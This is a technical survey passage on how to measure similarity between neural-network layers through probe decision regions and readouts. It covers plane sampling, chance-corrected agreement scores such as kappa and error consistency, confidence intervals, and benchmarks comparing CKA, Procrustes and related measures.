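### What lies on a truncated plane

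For photographs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, let $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$. The projection of $v_2$ onto $v_1$ is $p\,v_1$, where $p = (v_1\cdot v_2)/(v_1\cdot v_1)$, and what remains of $v_2$ is $w = v_2 - p\,v_1$, at right angles to $v_1$. The points of the truncated plane are

$$x = x_1 + \alpha\,\max(1,|p|)\,v_1 + \beta\,w, \qquad -0.1 \le \alpha, \beta \le 1.1.$$

(The printed formula omits the division by $v_1\cdot v_1$, without which the first side would have the wrong length.) If $p$ is between 0 and 1, the third photograph projects between the other two. The rectangle is then 1.2 times as long and 1.2 times as high as the triangle of photographs, so the triangle fills

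$$\frac{1/2}{1.2\times 1.2} \approx 0.35$$

of it. If $p$ is above 1, the rectangle gets longer while the triangle's area stays the same, and the share falls below 35 per cent. If $p$ is below −0.1, the formula leaves the third photograph outside the rectangle altogether. The public code may set the edges differently, so anyone who writes their own version should check this case.

At points outside the triangle, at least one photograph has a negative weight, so the image is not an ordinary blend. With $p = 0.5$, the corner at $\alpha = \beta = 1.1$ is $1.1\,x_3 + 0.55\,x_2 - 0.65\,x_1$. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel that is white in $x_2$ and $x_3$ and black in $x_1$ gets the value 1.65, which no photograph can contain.

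Few points resemble a photograph, even inside the triangle. The points where one photograph has at least 90 per cent of the weight form three small triangles, each with a hundredth of the full triangle's area. Together they contain about 26 of the 2,500 grid points. DRS therefore measures agreement almost entirely on strong blends and on points outside the triangle.

Somepalli and colleagues chose such planes because of mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Mixup's success suggested to them that decision regions have structure between photographs as well as at them. This reasoning supports sampling inside the triangle more strongly than sampling the other 65 per cent of the grid. Computing DRS separately inside and outside the triangle would show, without new predictions, whether the outer points drive a result.

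Agreement on blends shows that two probes extend what they learned from photographs in the same way. It can't show that either probe is right, because a blend of, for example, a cat and a truck has no correct label.

### Points far from the data

To examine predictions farther from real images, Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and drew planes, each through three shuffled images. The decision regions became large and smooth, with few borders. On planes through images of uniform random pixels, DenseNet, a convolutional network, labelled everything as bird, while ViT labelled everything as frog or automobile.

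On such inputs, two networks would agree almost everywhere if they default to the same class, such as "bird", and almost nowhere if they don't, regardless of their decision regions near photographs. These inputs can show that two classifiers have different defaults, which may matter for a system that receives unusual inputs, but they are a poor test of whether a layer's features have changed.

A lemma by Somepalli and colleagues gives a reason for this uniformity. The possible images form a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and the lemma assumes that a network's score for a class varies smoothly over this cube. In half of the cube, the score is at or below its median. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point is close to that half, so the score can be only slightly above the median nearly everywhere. Nearly every point is also close to the half where the score is at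 or above the median, so the score can be only slightly below it. A random image therefore almost always gets nearly the median score.

The guarantee weakens as the network gets steeper. Steepness is measured by $L$, scaled so that at $L = 1$ the score can go from 0 to 1 only over the full distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and $L = 5$, the lemma puts at least 99.98 per cent of random images within 0.1 of the median. But adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers can change their label when an image moves by a hundredth of that distance or less, and at $L = 100$ the bound guarantees nothing. The lemma explains why uniform regions are plausible, but the evidence that real networks have them comes from the planes.

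### Photographs the probes have and have not seen

Training photographs have the opposite problem. Once both probes label nearly all of them correctly, they must agree on nearly all of them, so further changes can't show up in the score. Agreement on these photographs shows at most that both probes have fitted the same labels.

Held-out photographs are the natural choice for testing whether two layers support the same classifications in ordinary use. They have correct labels, and the probes have not been trained on them. But accurate classifiers agree on most of them, so few differences show. Somepalli and colleagues compared runs of four architectures on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on 100,000 altered versions of them (flipped, cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured, for example) and on the planes. The table gives the percentage agreement.

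| Inputs | MLP-Mixer | ViT | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 82.55 | 86.94 | 95.96 | 96.24 |
| Altered test images | 69.89 | 78.44 | 84.02 | 84.79 |
| Planes | 66.51 | 75.13 | 83.74 | 86.61 |

The architectures rank in the same order on all three kinds of input. The gap between WideResNet-30 and ResNet-18 is ten times as large on the planes as on the test images, which supports the claim that planes are more sensitive. However, agreement is about as low on altered photographs as on the planes, and the photographs are still recognisable and correctly labelled. They may therefore be a better default for comparing probes than the blended images on the planes.

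Four architectures that differ a good deal are an easy test, though. The agreement between kinds of input may not hold for one layer at two epochs, where the differences are smaller. Scoring a few dozen pairs of epochs on both held-out photographs and planes would settle this with little compute.

The choice of photographs also matters when some training labels are false. If 20 per cent are false, a random triplet of training images has a 49 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled image ($1 - 0.8^3$). About half the planes in Sharon and Dar's noisy run therefore pass through an image that the network had to memorise. A low DRS in that run might reflect changes around those images, and planes through three test photographs would help to show whether it does.

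### Exact borders instead of a grid

A grid can miss a region that fits between its points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the borders on a two-dimensional slice exactly. It relies on activations such as ReLU, which make a network linear within each of many small polygons. The first layer's neurons cut the slice along straight lines. The second layer's neurons cut each resulting piece along straight lines again, and so on through the network. Within each final polygon, the borders between classes are also straight. Overlaying the maps of two probes would give the exact area on which they agree.

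The gain would be small for DRS. A border across a 50-by-50 grid passes through roughly 50 cells, and the errors in these cells largely cancel, so the estimated area is usually off by less than 1 per cent of the plane. The gain would be larger for fragment counts, because a patch smaller than a grid cell can go uncounted.

The method is also slow. Humayun and colleagues report that finding 1,000 polygons takes about 7 minutes for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. At that rate, 500 planes at each of the roughly 1,100 epochs in a ResNet-18 heatmap would take more than seven years. The method does not apply to a standard ViT, because its attention and activations are not piecewise linear. Checking a few ResNet planes is more realistic.

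If the first layer of ResNet-18 is linear in the pixels, each class score is linear across the plane. Its values at three points then determine it everywhere, so three passes through the layer are enough to compute the exact regions, instead of 2,500.

### Agreement that label frequencies produce

Plain agreement is higher than a true intersection over union (0.80 against 0.67, for example). It also has no fixed value for unrelated probes, which still agree on some points, and on more if both favour the same class.

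Suppose that each of two independent probes labels 60 per cent of the points as bird and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. They agree by chance on

$$p_e = 0.6^2 + 9\left(\frac{0.4}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.38$$

of the points. In general $p_e = \sum_c q_c q'_c$, where $q_c$ and $q'_c$ are the shares of points to which the two probes give class $c$. Cohen's kappa, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, rescales the observed agreement $p_o$ so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

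$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

An observed agreement of 0.70 gives a kappa of $(0.70 - 0.38)/(1 - 0.38) \approx 0.52$. For a second pair of probes that predict all ten classes equally often, chance agreement is only 0.10, so an observed agreement of 0.65 gives a kappa of 0.61. The first pair is therefore more similar under plain DRS, but less similar under kappa. This could happen within one heatmap if the probes at some epochs predict one class much more often than the others.

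Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a share of copied labels. If the second probe copies the first one's label on a random share of the points and otherwise picks a label at random with the same frequencies, kappa equals the copied share. In the example, copying 52 per cent of the labels and matching 38 per cent of the rest by chance gives a total agreement of 0.70. If the two probes have different label frequencies, kappa also depends on that mismatch, so the frequencies should be reported with it.

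For DRS, one also has to decide whether to count class frequencies within each plane or over all planes. Each class may get a tenth of the points over all 500 planes, but on a single plane through a cat, a dog and a frog, most labels will be one of those three. If three classes share each plane equally, chance agreement within a plane is 1/3, and correcting for it lowers an observed agreement of 0.70 to 0.55. With frequencies pooled over all planes, chance agreement is 1/10 and the corrected score is 0.67.

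Pooled kappa counts it as agreement when both probes recognise which classes are present on a plane. Kappa within planes measures whether they also put the borders in similar places, which seems closer to what "decision region similarity" suggests. Averaging $p_o$ and $p_e$ over the planes before computing kappa avoids dividing by zero on planes where both probes predict the same single class.

### Agreement that accuracy forces

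On labelled images there is a second reason for high agreement. If two classifiers have accuracies $a$ and $b$, the first is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the images and the second on $1-b$. On all other images both are correct and therefore agree, so their agreement is at least

$$1 - (1-a) - (1-b) = a + b - 1.$$

Two classifiers with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 must agree on at least 0.85 of the images. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, the highest possible agreement is $1 - |a-b|$, because the more accurate classifier must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. As probes improve over training, their agreement on photographs can rise just because their accuracy does, so a bright block in a heatmap may reflect accuracy more than similarity.

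Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction that rescales the observed disagreement so that its minimum possible value is 0 and its maximum is 1. Applied to the test-image agreements above, with the average accuracies of the SGD runs, it gives 0.43 for ResNet-18, 0.27 for ViT and 0.49 for MLP-Mixer. By this measure, ViT runs are the most alike, although their plain agreement is 9 points below that of ResNet-18 runs. ViT makes many more errors, so the maximum possible disagreement between its runs is much higher.

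Another approach compares errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to study whether image networks and people find the same pictures difficult. It counts the images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, then uses kappa to correct for the agreement expected by chance, $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the classifiers' accuracies. When both accuracies are 0.90, chance agreement is 0.82. Consistency was higher among convolutional networks than among people, but it was little above chance between networks and people.

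Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They compare this to two sorting algorithms that return the same list by different steps. Similarly, two layers may represent inputs differently even if their probes draw the same regions.

Error consistency treats two different wrong labels as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are always wrong but never give the same wrong answer would score a perfect 1. They developed CAPA for language models answering multiple-choice questions. It counts only identical answers as agreement, and its chance level assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Using CAPA, they found that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models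 make more similar mistakes.

CAPA can also use probabilities in place of labels, so that outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) no longer count as a complete disagreement. However, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, so uncertainty lowers the score even when the outputs are identical. If two identical models always assign probability 0.6 to the correct one of two options, their observed agreement and chance level are both 0.52, and CAPA is 0. Labels are therefore safer for probes that stop training early and whose predictions remain uncertain.

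The last column of the table gives four scores for two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate on ten classes, predict each class equally often and never misclassify the same image.

| Score | What counts as agreement | Chance level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | Same label | None | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | Same label | $\sum_c q_c q'_c$ | 0.78 |
| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ | −0.11 |
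| CAPA with labels | Same label | $ab + (1-a)(1-b)/9$ | −0.06 |

Kappa remains high because it corrects only for label frequencies, while the last two scores show that the errors overlap less than expected by chance. Those two scores require correct labels, which plane points lack, so kappa is the practical correction for DRS. The two scores also don't help on training images that the probes fit perfectly. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is 0 whenever exactly one classifier makes no errors, and it is undefined when neither makes any.

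### How precise a DRS value is

The 1.25 million points used to compute DRS are not independent, because neighbouring points on a plane are nearly the same image and usually get the same label. The 2,500 points on one plane therefore carry far less information than 2,500 separate images. For a DRS of 0.80, independent points would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/1{,}250{,}000} \approx 0.0004$, so the actual standard error is larger than that.

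The independent units are the planes. Let $d_j$ be the agreement on plane $j$ and $s$ the standard deviation of these values over the $N$ planes. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Sharon and Dar don't report the spread, but it could be large, partly because the mix of classes varies. With ten equal classes, 28 per cent of random triplets include a repeated class. If $s$ is 0.15, the standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.007$, nearly 19 times the naive value, and a 95 per cent interval is about 0.80 ± 0.013. The 1.25 million points would then give the same precision as about 3,600 independent ones, or seven per plane.

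A finer grid would hardly reduce the standard error, but using 2,500 planes with 500 points each would reduce it to about 0.003 with the same number of predictions.

Sharon and Dar used the same 500 triplets for all their DRS experiments, which makes comparisons between pairs of epochs more precise. A plane with high agreement for one pair probably has high agreement for another, so much of the variation cancels when the two values are subtracted plane by plane. If the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be 0.004, compared with 0.009 for two separate sets of planes. But any peculiarity of those 500 planes affects the whole heatmap. Repeating a few cells with new triplets would reveal it.

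Because kappa is a ratio, its 95 per cent interval is easier to get from a bootstrap than from a formula. Each repetition draws 500 planes at random with replacement, keeps all the points of each plane together, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives the interval. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) uses a bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions to compare classification rules, and applies each resample to every rule so that the comparisons stay paired. Its intervals leave out variation from training. Intervals from resampling planes would likewise leave out the noise floor of the probes and differences between training runs of the network.

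Confidence intervals can change the conclusions drawn from agreement scores. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped intervals for a well-known ranking of 52 networks by their error consistency with people. The gap between people and networks remained, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with accuracies near 75 per cent and no higher than 90 per cent.

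### What to report

A DRS result is much easier to interpret if it comes with the following:

- the source of the photographs (training or held-out), the number of planes, the edges of the rectangle and any clipping of impossible pixel values
- DRS inside and outside the triangle, and agreement on held-out photographs with both probes' accuracies
- the label frequencies of both probes, and kappa with a note on whether its chance level is pooled or within planes
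- an interval computed over planes, with paired differences for any claim that one pair of epochs is more similar than another
- the agreement between retrained probes on the same layer, which no interval over planes can replace

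## Other readout comparisons and tests against model behaviour

DRS keeps only the label each probe gives at each sampled point. Other measures compare fitted readouts on ordinary inputs without mapping regions, and some keep information that labels discard. Researchers have also tested which similarity measures track differences in networks' behaviour.

### Transferred discrepancy

Four years before DRS, Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Transferred Discrepancy*, proposed a closely related measure. They freeze two networks, train a new output head on each for some downstream task, and average the difference between the heads' predictions:

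$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(\hat y_1(x_i),\,\hat y_2(x_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_1(x_i)$ and $\hat y_2(x_i)$ are the two heads' predictions for input $x_i$, and $d$ is any symmetric measure of how much two predictions differ. For classification, $d$ is 1 if the predicted labels differ and 0 otherwise, so $1 - \mathrm{TD}$ is the share of inputs to which both heads assign the same label. This is the DRS formula applied to test images instead of planes.

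The downstream task can differ from the one the networks learned. To test how much this difference matters, Feng and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five groups, or into two, and trained pairs of networks on the same groups from different random weights. They then fitted heads for all three versions of the task, with ten, five and two classes. The last three columns of the table give the share of test images on which a pair's two heads disagreed, averaged over ten repeats.

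| Both networks trained on | 1 − CKA | Heads for ten classes | Heads for five groups | Heads for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | 0.08 | 21.4% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Two groups | 0.04 | 37.5% | 26.3% | 1.6% |

CKA is higher for the pair of networks trained on two groups, but their ten-class heads disagree far more often. This is probably because these networks share one dominant component, which separates the two groups, but differ in the smaller components that distinguish the ten classes.

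Accuracy probably contributes too. Heads on the five-group networks reached about 80 per cent accuracy on the ten classes. Heads on the two-group networks are presumably less accurate, which allows more disagreement.

Feng and colleagues conclude that networks with different starting weights do not learn the same features. They contrast this with the result of Kornblith and colleagues, who used CKA and found the features nearly identical. The two findings are compatible if such networks share their large components but not their small ones.

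For linear regression without a penalty, TD has a closed form. If $K_Xz$ is again the best readout of a target $z$ from $X$, then

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert K_Xz - K_Yz\rVert^2.$$

This is the gap behind GULP, for a single target and with $\lambda = 0$. Feng and colleagues point out that rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged. In fact any invertible linear map does, as for other unpenalised probes with a unique optimum. For two layers of equal width $p$, they also prove that the average of TD over random targets the layers can jointly express is

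$$\frac{2p}{p+2}\left(1 - R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\right),$$

where $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean squared CCA. This fits the earlier derivation of CCA from unpenalised readouts.

Their formula for the worst target, however, can give a larger value for correlated directions than for unrelated ones. It is the maximum of $2(1-\sigma)(1+\sigma)^2$ over the canonical correlations $\sigma$, which gives 2 for unrelated directions but 2.37 for directions with a correlation of 1/3. This happens because their worst target is the sum of one pattern from each layer, and the variance of that sum grows with the correlation. Dividing by the target's variance leaves $1-\sigma^2$, which falls as the correlation rises.

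Feng and colleagues also used TD to compare training methods. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images lowered the disagreement between two runs from 28 to 21.5 per cent, and adding random noise to the images raised it again to 25 per cent. Flipping and cropping are known to help and noise to hurt, so Feng and colleagues suggest that lower disagreement is a sign of better features. Higher accuracy alone could produce this pattern, but it is a poorer explanation of why adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network, reduced disagreement to 18 per cent even though it lowers accuracy.

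### Decision variable correlation

The decision variable correlation (DVC) of Qian and colleagues keeps the strength of each decision, which DRS discards. For a pair of classes such as cats and dogs, they first reduce each representation to 25 principal components. They then use linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, to find the direction $w$ that best separates the two classes. The decision variable of image $i$ is its position along that direction, $d_i = w\cdot h_i$. DVC is the correlation between the decision variables of two representations $A$ and $B$,

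$$\rho(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\left(d_i^A,\,d_i^B\right),$$

computed over the images of one class at a time and averaged over all classes and pairs.

Each correlation covers only one class, so it is not raised by both representations separating cats from dogs. It is high only if the same cats fall closer to the dog side in both. Suppose positive decision variables mean cat, and three cats have values of 5, 3 and 1 in one layer and 2, 3 and 4 in another. Both probes label all three correctly, so their labels agree, but the correlation is −1.

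DVC doesn't depend on where the border lies. Adding 10 to every decision variable in one layer could change every "dog" label to "cat" without changing the correlation. DVC is therefore useful for checking whether two layers order images alike, but it can't replace a comparison of their labels.

Noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying signals are identical. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split the neurons of each representation into two halves, compute decision variables from each half, and divide the correlation between the representations by the correlation within them:

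$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\left[\rho(A_1,B_1)\,\rho(A_1,B_2)\,\rho(A_2,B_1)\,\rho(A_2,B_2)\right]^{1/4}}{\left[\rho(A_1,A_2)\,\rho(B_1,B_2)\right]^{1/2}}.$$

If the halves of $A$ correlate at 0.81, the halves of $B$ correlate at 0.64, and all four cross-correlations are 0.36, the corrected value is $0.36/0.72 = 0.5$. The correction assumes the noise is additive and independent between the halves. The correction resembles the noise floor for DRS, but it measures how much the result depends on the choice of neurons rather than on the probe's random seed.

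If the layers are not reduced to principal components, many directions in a very wide layer separate the classes about equally well, and two copies of the same representation could end up with poorly correlated decision variables. But the reduction removes low-variance directions, so DVC could miss class information in a small component, as CKA does. Qian and colleagues report that their results are robust to such choices.

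The DVC comparison used recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons per animal in V4 and IT, two visual areas of the brain. For the networks, the comparison used the layer before the output in 43 ImageNet-trained models shown the same images.

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| Monkey with monkey | 0.57 |
| Monkey with 43 ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
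| Monkey with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkey with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resemble the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Ordinary networks were about as similar to one another as the two monkeys were, and more similar within a family of architectures than across families. The high similarity among adversarially trained networks fits the TD result and shows that training can make networks agree with each other without making them more like a brain. The benchmark of 0.57 is uncertain because it comes from only two animals.

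These results conflict with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who had found that error consistency was high among networks but barely above chance between networks and people. Qian and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to accuracy. If two observers' accuracies differ by $d$, their error consistency can be at most

$$\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2},$$

which is 0.45 for a gap of 30 percentage points. They attribute another part to the decoder. The earlier work had combined the probabilities of related ImageNet classes, which biased the networks towards certain answers, so networks with the same bias also shared errors. When Qian and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to each monkey and network in their own data, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks and was 0.22 between the monkeys. Between networks and monkeys it averaged 0.13. The readout had therefore changed the conclusion, just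 as probe training can change DRS.

### What one representation adds to another

TD and DVC compare two fitted readouts. Almudévar and Ortega instead ask how much better a readout could become if it had access to both representations. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and write $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z)$ for the lowest average cross-entropy loss with which a predictor in the family can predict a target $T$ from a representation $Z$. The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is then

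$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to T\mid Z_1) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z_1) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z_1,Z_2).$$

If the best linear probe on one layer has a loss of 0.50 and the best linear probe on both layers together has a loss of 0.40, the second layer adds 0.10. Two representations are functionally similar for $T$ if neither adds anything:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to T\mid Z_1) = I_{\mathcal V}(Z_1\to T\mid Z_2) = 0.$$

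For representational similarity, each representation becomes the target in turn. Access to the network's input $x$ must not make $Z_2$ any easier to predict from $Z_1$,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\mid Z_1, x) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\mid Z_1),$$

and the same must hold with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exchanged. In the deterministic case, this means that a permitted predictor can reconstruct each representation from the other.

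Almudévar and Ortega's main theorem is that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose correct answer is fixed by the input. It requires that composing two permitted functions gives another permitted function, as with linear maps. If a permitted function reconstructs $Z_2$ exactly from $Z_1$, any readout of $Z_2$ also works on the reconstruction. The converse fails because two layers can keep the same information about the classes but discard different irrelevant details. They also prove that functional similarity on a fine-grained task implies functional similarity on any coarser version of it, such as distinguishing animals from vehicles instead of ten separate classes.

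The theorem requires exact reconstruction, and a nearly perfect score does not guarantee that two layers have the same linear readouts. In the earlier example with four inputs, a linear map from $(10n, z)$ explains 99 per cent of the variance in $(10n, u)$, but only the first layer has a linear readout of the class $z$. Such cases may be rare in trained networks. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained models and found that the share of functionally similar pairs approached 1 as the reconstruction score approached 1. Many pairs with low scores were also functionally similar.

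To measure functional similarity, they used stitching, in which a small trained map carries one layer's activations into the later part of another network. Their score is the accuracy after stitching divided by the second network's original accuracy, taken in the direction where this ratio is lower. If one layer contains all the class information of another and more, stitching may work in one direction and fail in the other. DRS can't express this difference because it gives a single number for both directions. However, a stitched network can match the original's accuracy while making errors on different images, which a comparison of labels would detect.

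Almudévar and Ortega also checked what CKA measures in practice. Among fully connected networks, it closely tracked how well a rotation and a uniform scaling could map one layer onto the other ($R^2 = 0.94$). Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two layers rank pairs of inputs by distance, tracked this nearly as closely ($R^2 = 0.91$). Measures like CKA need no fitted map, so they avoid the optimisation noise of stitching, but Almudévar and Ortega describe them as empirical proxies for usable information, not strict estimates.

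### Which measures track behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt ran the first test of similarity measures against probes in 2021. They compared CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance in the language model BERT and in a ResNet. They varied the random seed or deleted principal components, then checked whether each measure detected the changes that affected probe accuracy. Procrustes distance did well overall. Later studies have tested more measures and replaced accuracy with finer descriptions of behaviour, since two equally accurate models can make different errors.

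The largest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests, nearly all on the last hidden layer. Two use the models' predictions as the standard. For each dataset, ten models differ only in their training seeds, and a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs whose accuracies or individual outputs differ more. Three tests use groups of models trained with different shares of random labels, different artificial shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of augmentation. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. In the last test, similarity should fall as two layers of one network get farther apart.

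The table gives results for GraphSAGE (a graph network), BERT and ResNet-18. The first three columns give the rank correlation between each measure and the difference in the models' output probabilities. The fourth shows how well a measure separates ResNet-18 models trained with different shares of random labels, and the fifth shows how well it follows the order of layers. In every column, higher is better and 1 is perfect.

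| Measure | Outputs, GraphSAGE | Outputs, BERT | Outputs, ResNet-18 | Random labels | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard (shared nearest neighbours) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| GULP | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

No measure did best everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best for vision. GULP tracked outputs badly, even though it is derived directly from readouts. For BERT, pairs of models that GULP rated as more similar tended to differ more in their outputs. This may be because GULP averages over all targets, but it also depends heavily on $\lambda$, and Klabunde and colleagues did not vary the measures' parameters.

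Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, obtained a clearer ranking. They compared eight similarity measures on 19 vision models, some untrained, and 20 datasets. To define behaviour, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations, usually from the layer before the output. They compared the readouts on held-out images in nine ways, including correlations between class probabilities, agreement on which images are correct, and similarity of confusion matrices. For each measure, they correlated the table of similarities between models with the corresponding table for behaviour.

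| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a measure common in neuroscience, scores how well ridge regression predicts one model's activations from another's. Bo and colleagues suggest it does poorly because a flexible linear map can fit a complex representation to a much simpler one. In their data, trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones well. Such flexibility would also explain why CCA, which is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, came last.

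These correlations may depend heavily on the untrained models, because a measure could score well just by separating trained from untrained models. Every behavioural metric clearly separated these two groups, but most barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers. The three best measures were also the ones that most strongly separated trained from untrained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied coarse differences. Recomputing the correlations among trained models alone would be a simple check.

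The prediction tests in ReSi avoid this problem because their models differ only in random seed. CKA's correlation with output differences in these tests was 0.30 for ResNet-18, well below 0.66. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to small changes, such as those in one layer between two late epochs. It is still an imperfect guide because ReSi compares models at the end of separate training runs, mainly using their last hidden layers.

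### No benchmark tests probe regions

None of these benchmarks includes a measure based on probe regions. ReSi's 24 measures and the eight tested by Bo and colleagues compare activations or the relations between them, and Ding and colleagues tested only CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance. The benchmarks use agreement between predictions as the standard for judging these measures.

Adding DRS to them would therefore be partly circular. In the study by Bo and colleagues, a score for how often two linear readouts give the same label on held-out images would be close to the behavioural metrics. A fairer test would use DRS to predict something it does not already contain. One could compute it on planes with probes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then see how well it predicts whether the same layers agree on held-out photographs, on the mistakes they make or on a task with other labels. One could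 test CKA the same way. If DRS did better on the ten classes but worse on other labels, that would show both the benefit and the drawback of its dependence on a target.

### Language models that agree on the answer

Some readouts need no probe training. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, study whether researchers can use an open language model to explain a closed one. They asked eleven models the true-or-false questions of BoolQ, each about a short passage. If $h$ is a model's final normalised activation vector and $u_t$ the output weights for word $t$, the log-odds of "true" over "false" are

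$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = h\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}).$$

The softmax's normalising term cancels in the log-odds, so they are a linear readout of $h$. They are also available for closed models whose interfaces report word probabilities.

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement between two models by prediction fidelity, the squared correlation of their log-odds over all questions. With the log-odds of the two models as centered vectors $a$ and $b$, this is

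$$\frac{(a\cdot b)^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is exactly linear CKA for representations with a single column. Prediction fidelity is thus a CKA of readouts instead of whole layers. Their second measure, attribution fidelity, concerns the reasons for an answer. They delete one sentence of the prompt at a time, record how far the log-odds move, and compute the squared correlation of these changes between models.

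Among the ten pairs formed by five open models, median prediction fidelity was 0.65 and median attribution fidelity was 0.40. Across all eleven models, the medians were 0.72 and 0.45. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, attribution fidelity was only 0.17. Models that give the same answers therefore often rely on different parts of the passage.

Much of the prediction agreement arises because both models' predictions track the correct answer. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", prediction fidelity falls to 0.50 and attribution fidelity is 0.43. For "false", the values are 0.41 and 0.43, so prediction fidelity no longer exceeds attribution fidelity. DVC avoids this effect by correlating within each class, but DRS and an ordinary correlation of scores do not remove it.

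Internal similarity was a poor predictor of what determined the models' answers. The five open models distributed their attention over the prompt very similarly (median squared correlation 0.90), but one model's attention explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence shifted the models' final activations by similar amounts (0.84), but the shifts' directions relative to the readout agreed much less (0.20). A measure of only the size of internal changes would therefore overstate how similarly the models use a sentence.

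An average over many arbitrary readouts could also make the opposite error and miss that two models increasingly agree on the one readout the task requires. Chlenski and colleagues applied the true-or-false readout at every layer of the open models, and agreement between models emerged about halfway through. For comparison, they used 256 readouts that contrast randomly chosen words, such as "fun" and "new", and agreement on these stayed low and fell with depth.

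### The case for readouts and the case for geometry

Feng and colleagues argue for comparing features through readouts because practitioners rarely judge features by their numerical values. Practitioners train an output head and look at the results, so a measure of difference should be based on those results too. Qian and colleagues make a similar argument for brains: two observers can share a decision strategy while differing in many features irrelevant to the decision, and a comparison of overall geometry would count those differences. However, a readout comparison requires someone to choose the task. Feng and colleagues propose taking the maximum of TD over a set of tasks, but a task outside the set can still reveal a difference.

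Geometric comparisons don't require labels, so they can be applied to layers whose function is unknown, and they also cover tasks nobody has thought of yet. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem is the strongest version of this argument, because if one layer can reconstruct another, any readout of the second can also be obtained from the first. However, they don't recommend a universal measure. They think researchers have to decide which predictors matter for their purpose, and two layers that look different when only rotations are allowed may be equivalent when general linear maps are allowed.

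Bo and colleagues want geometric measures to track behaviour closely enough that they do not report high internal similarity for models that behave very differently. They do not object when a measure finds internal differences between models that behave alike, because large networks can compute the same function in different ways, and finding those differences is one reason to look inside a network.
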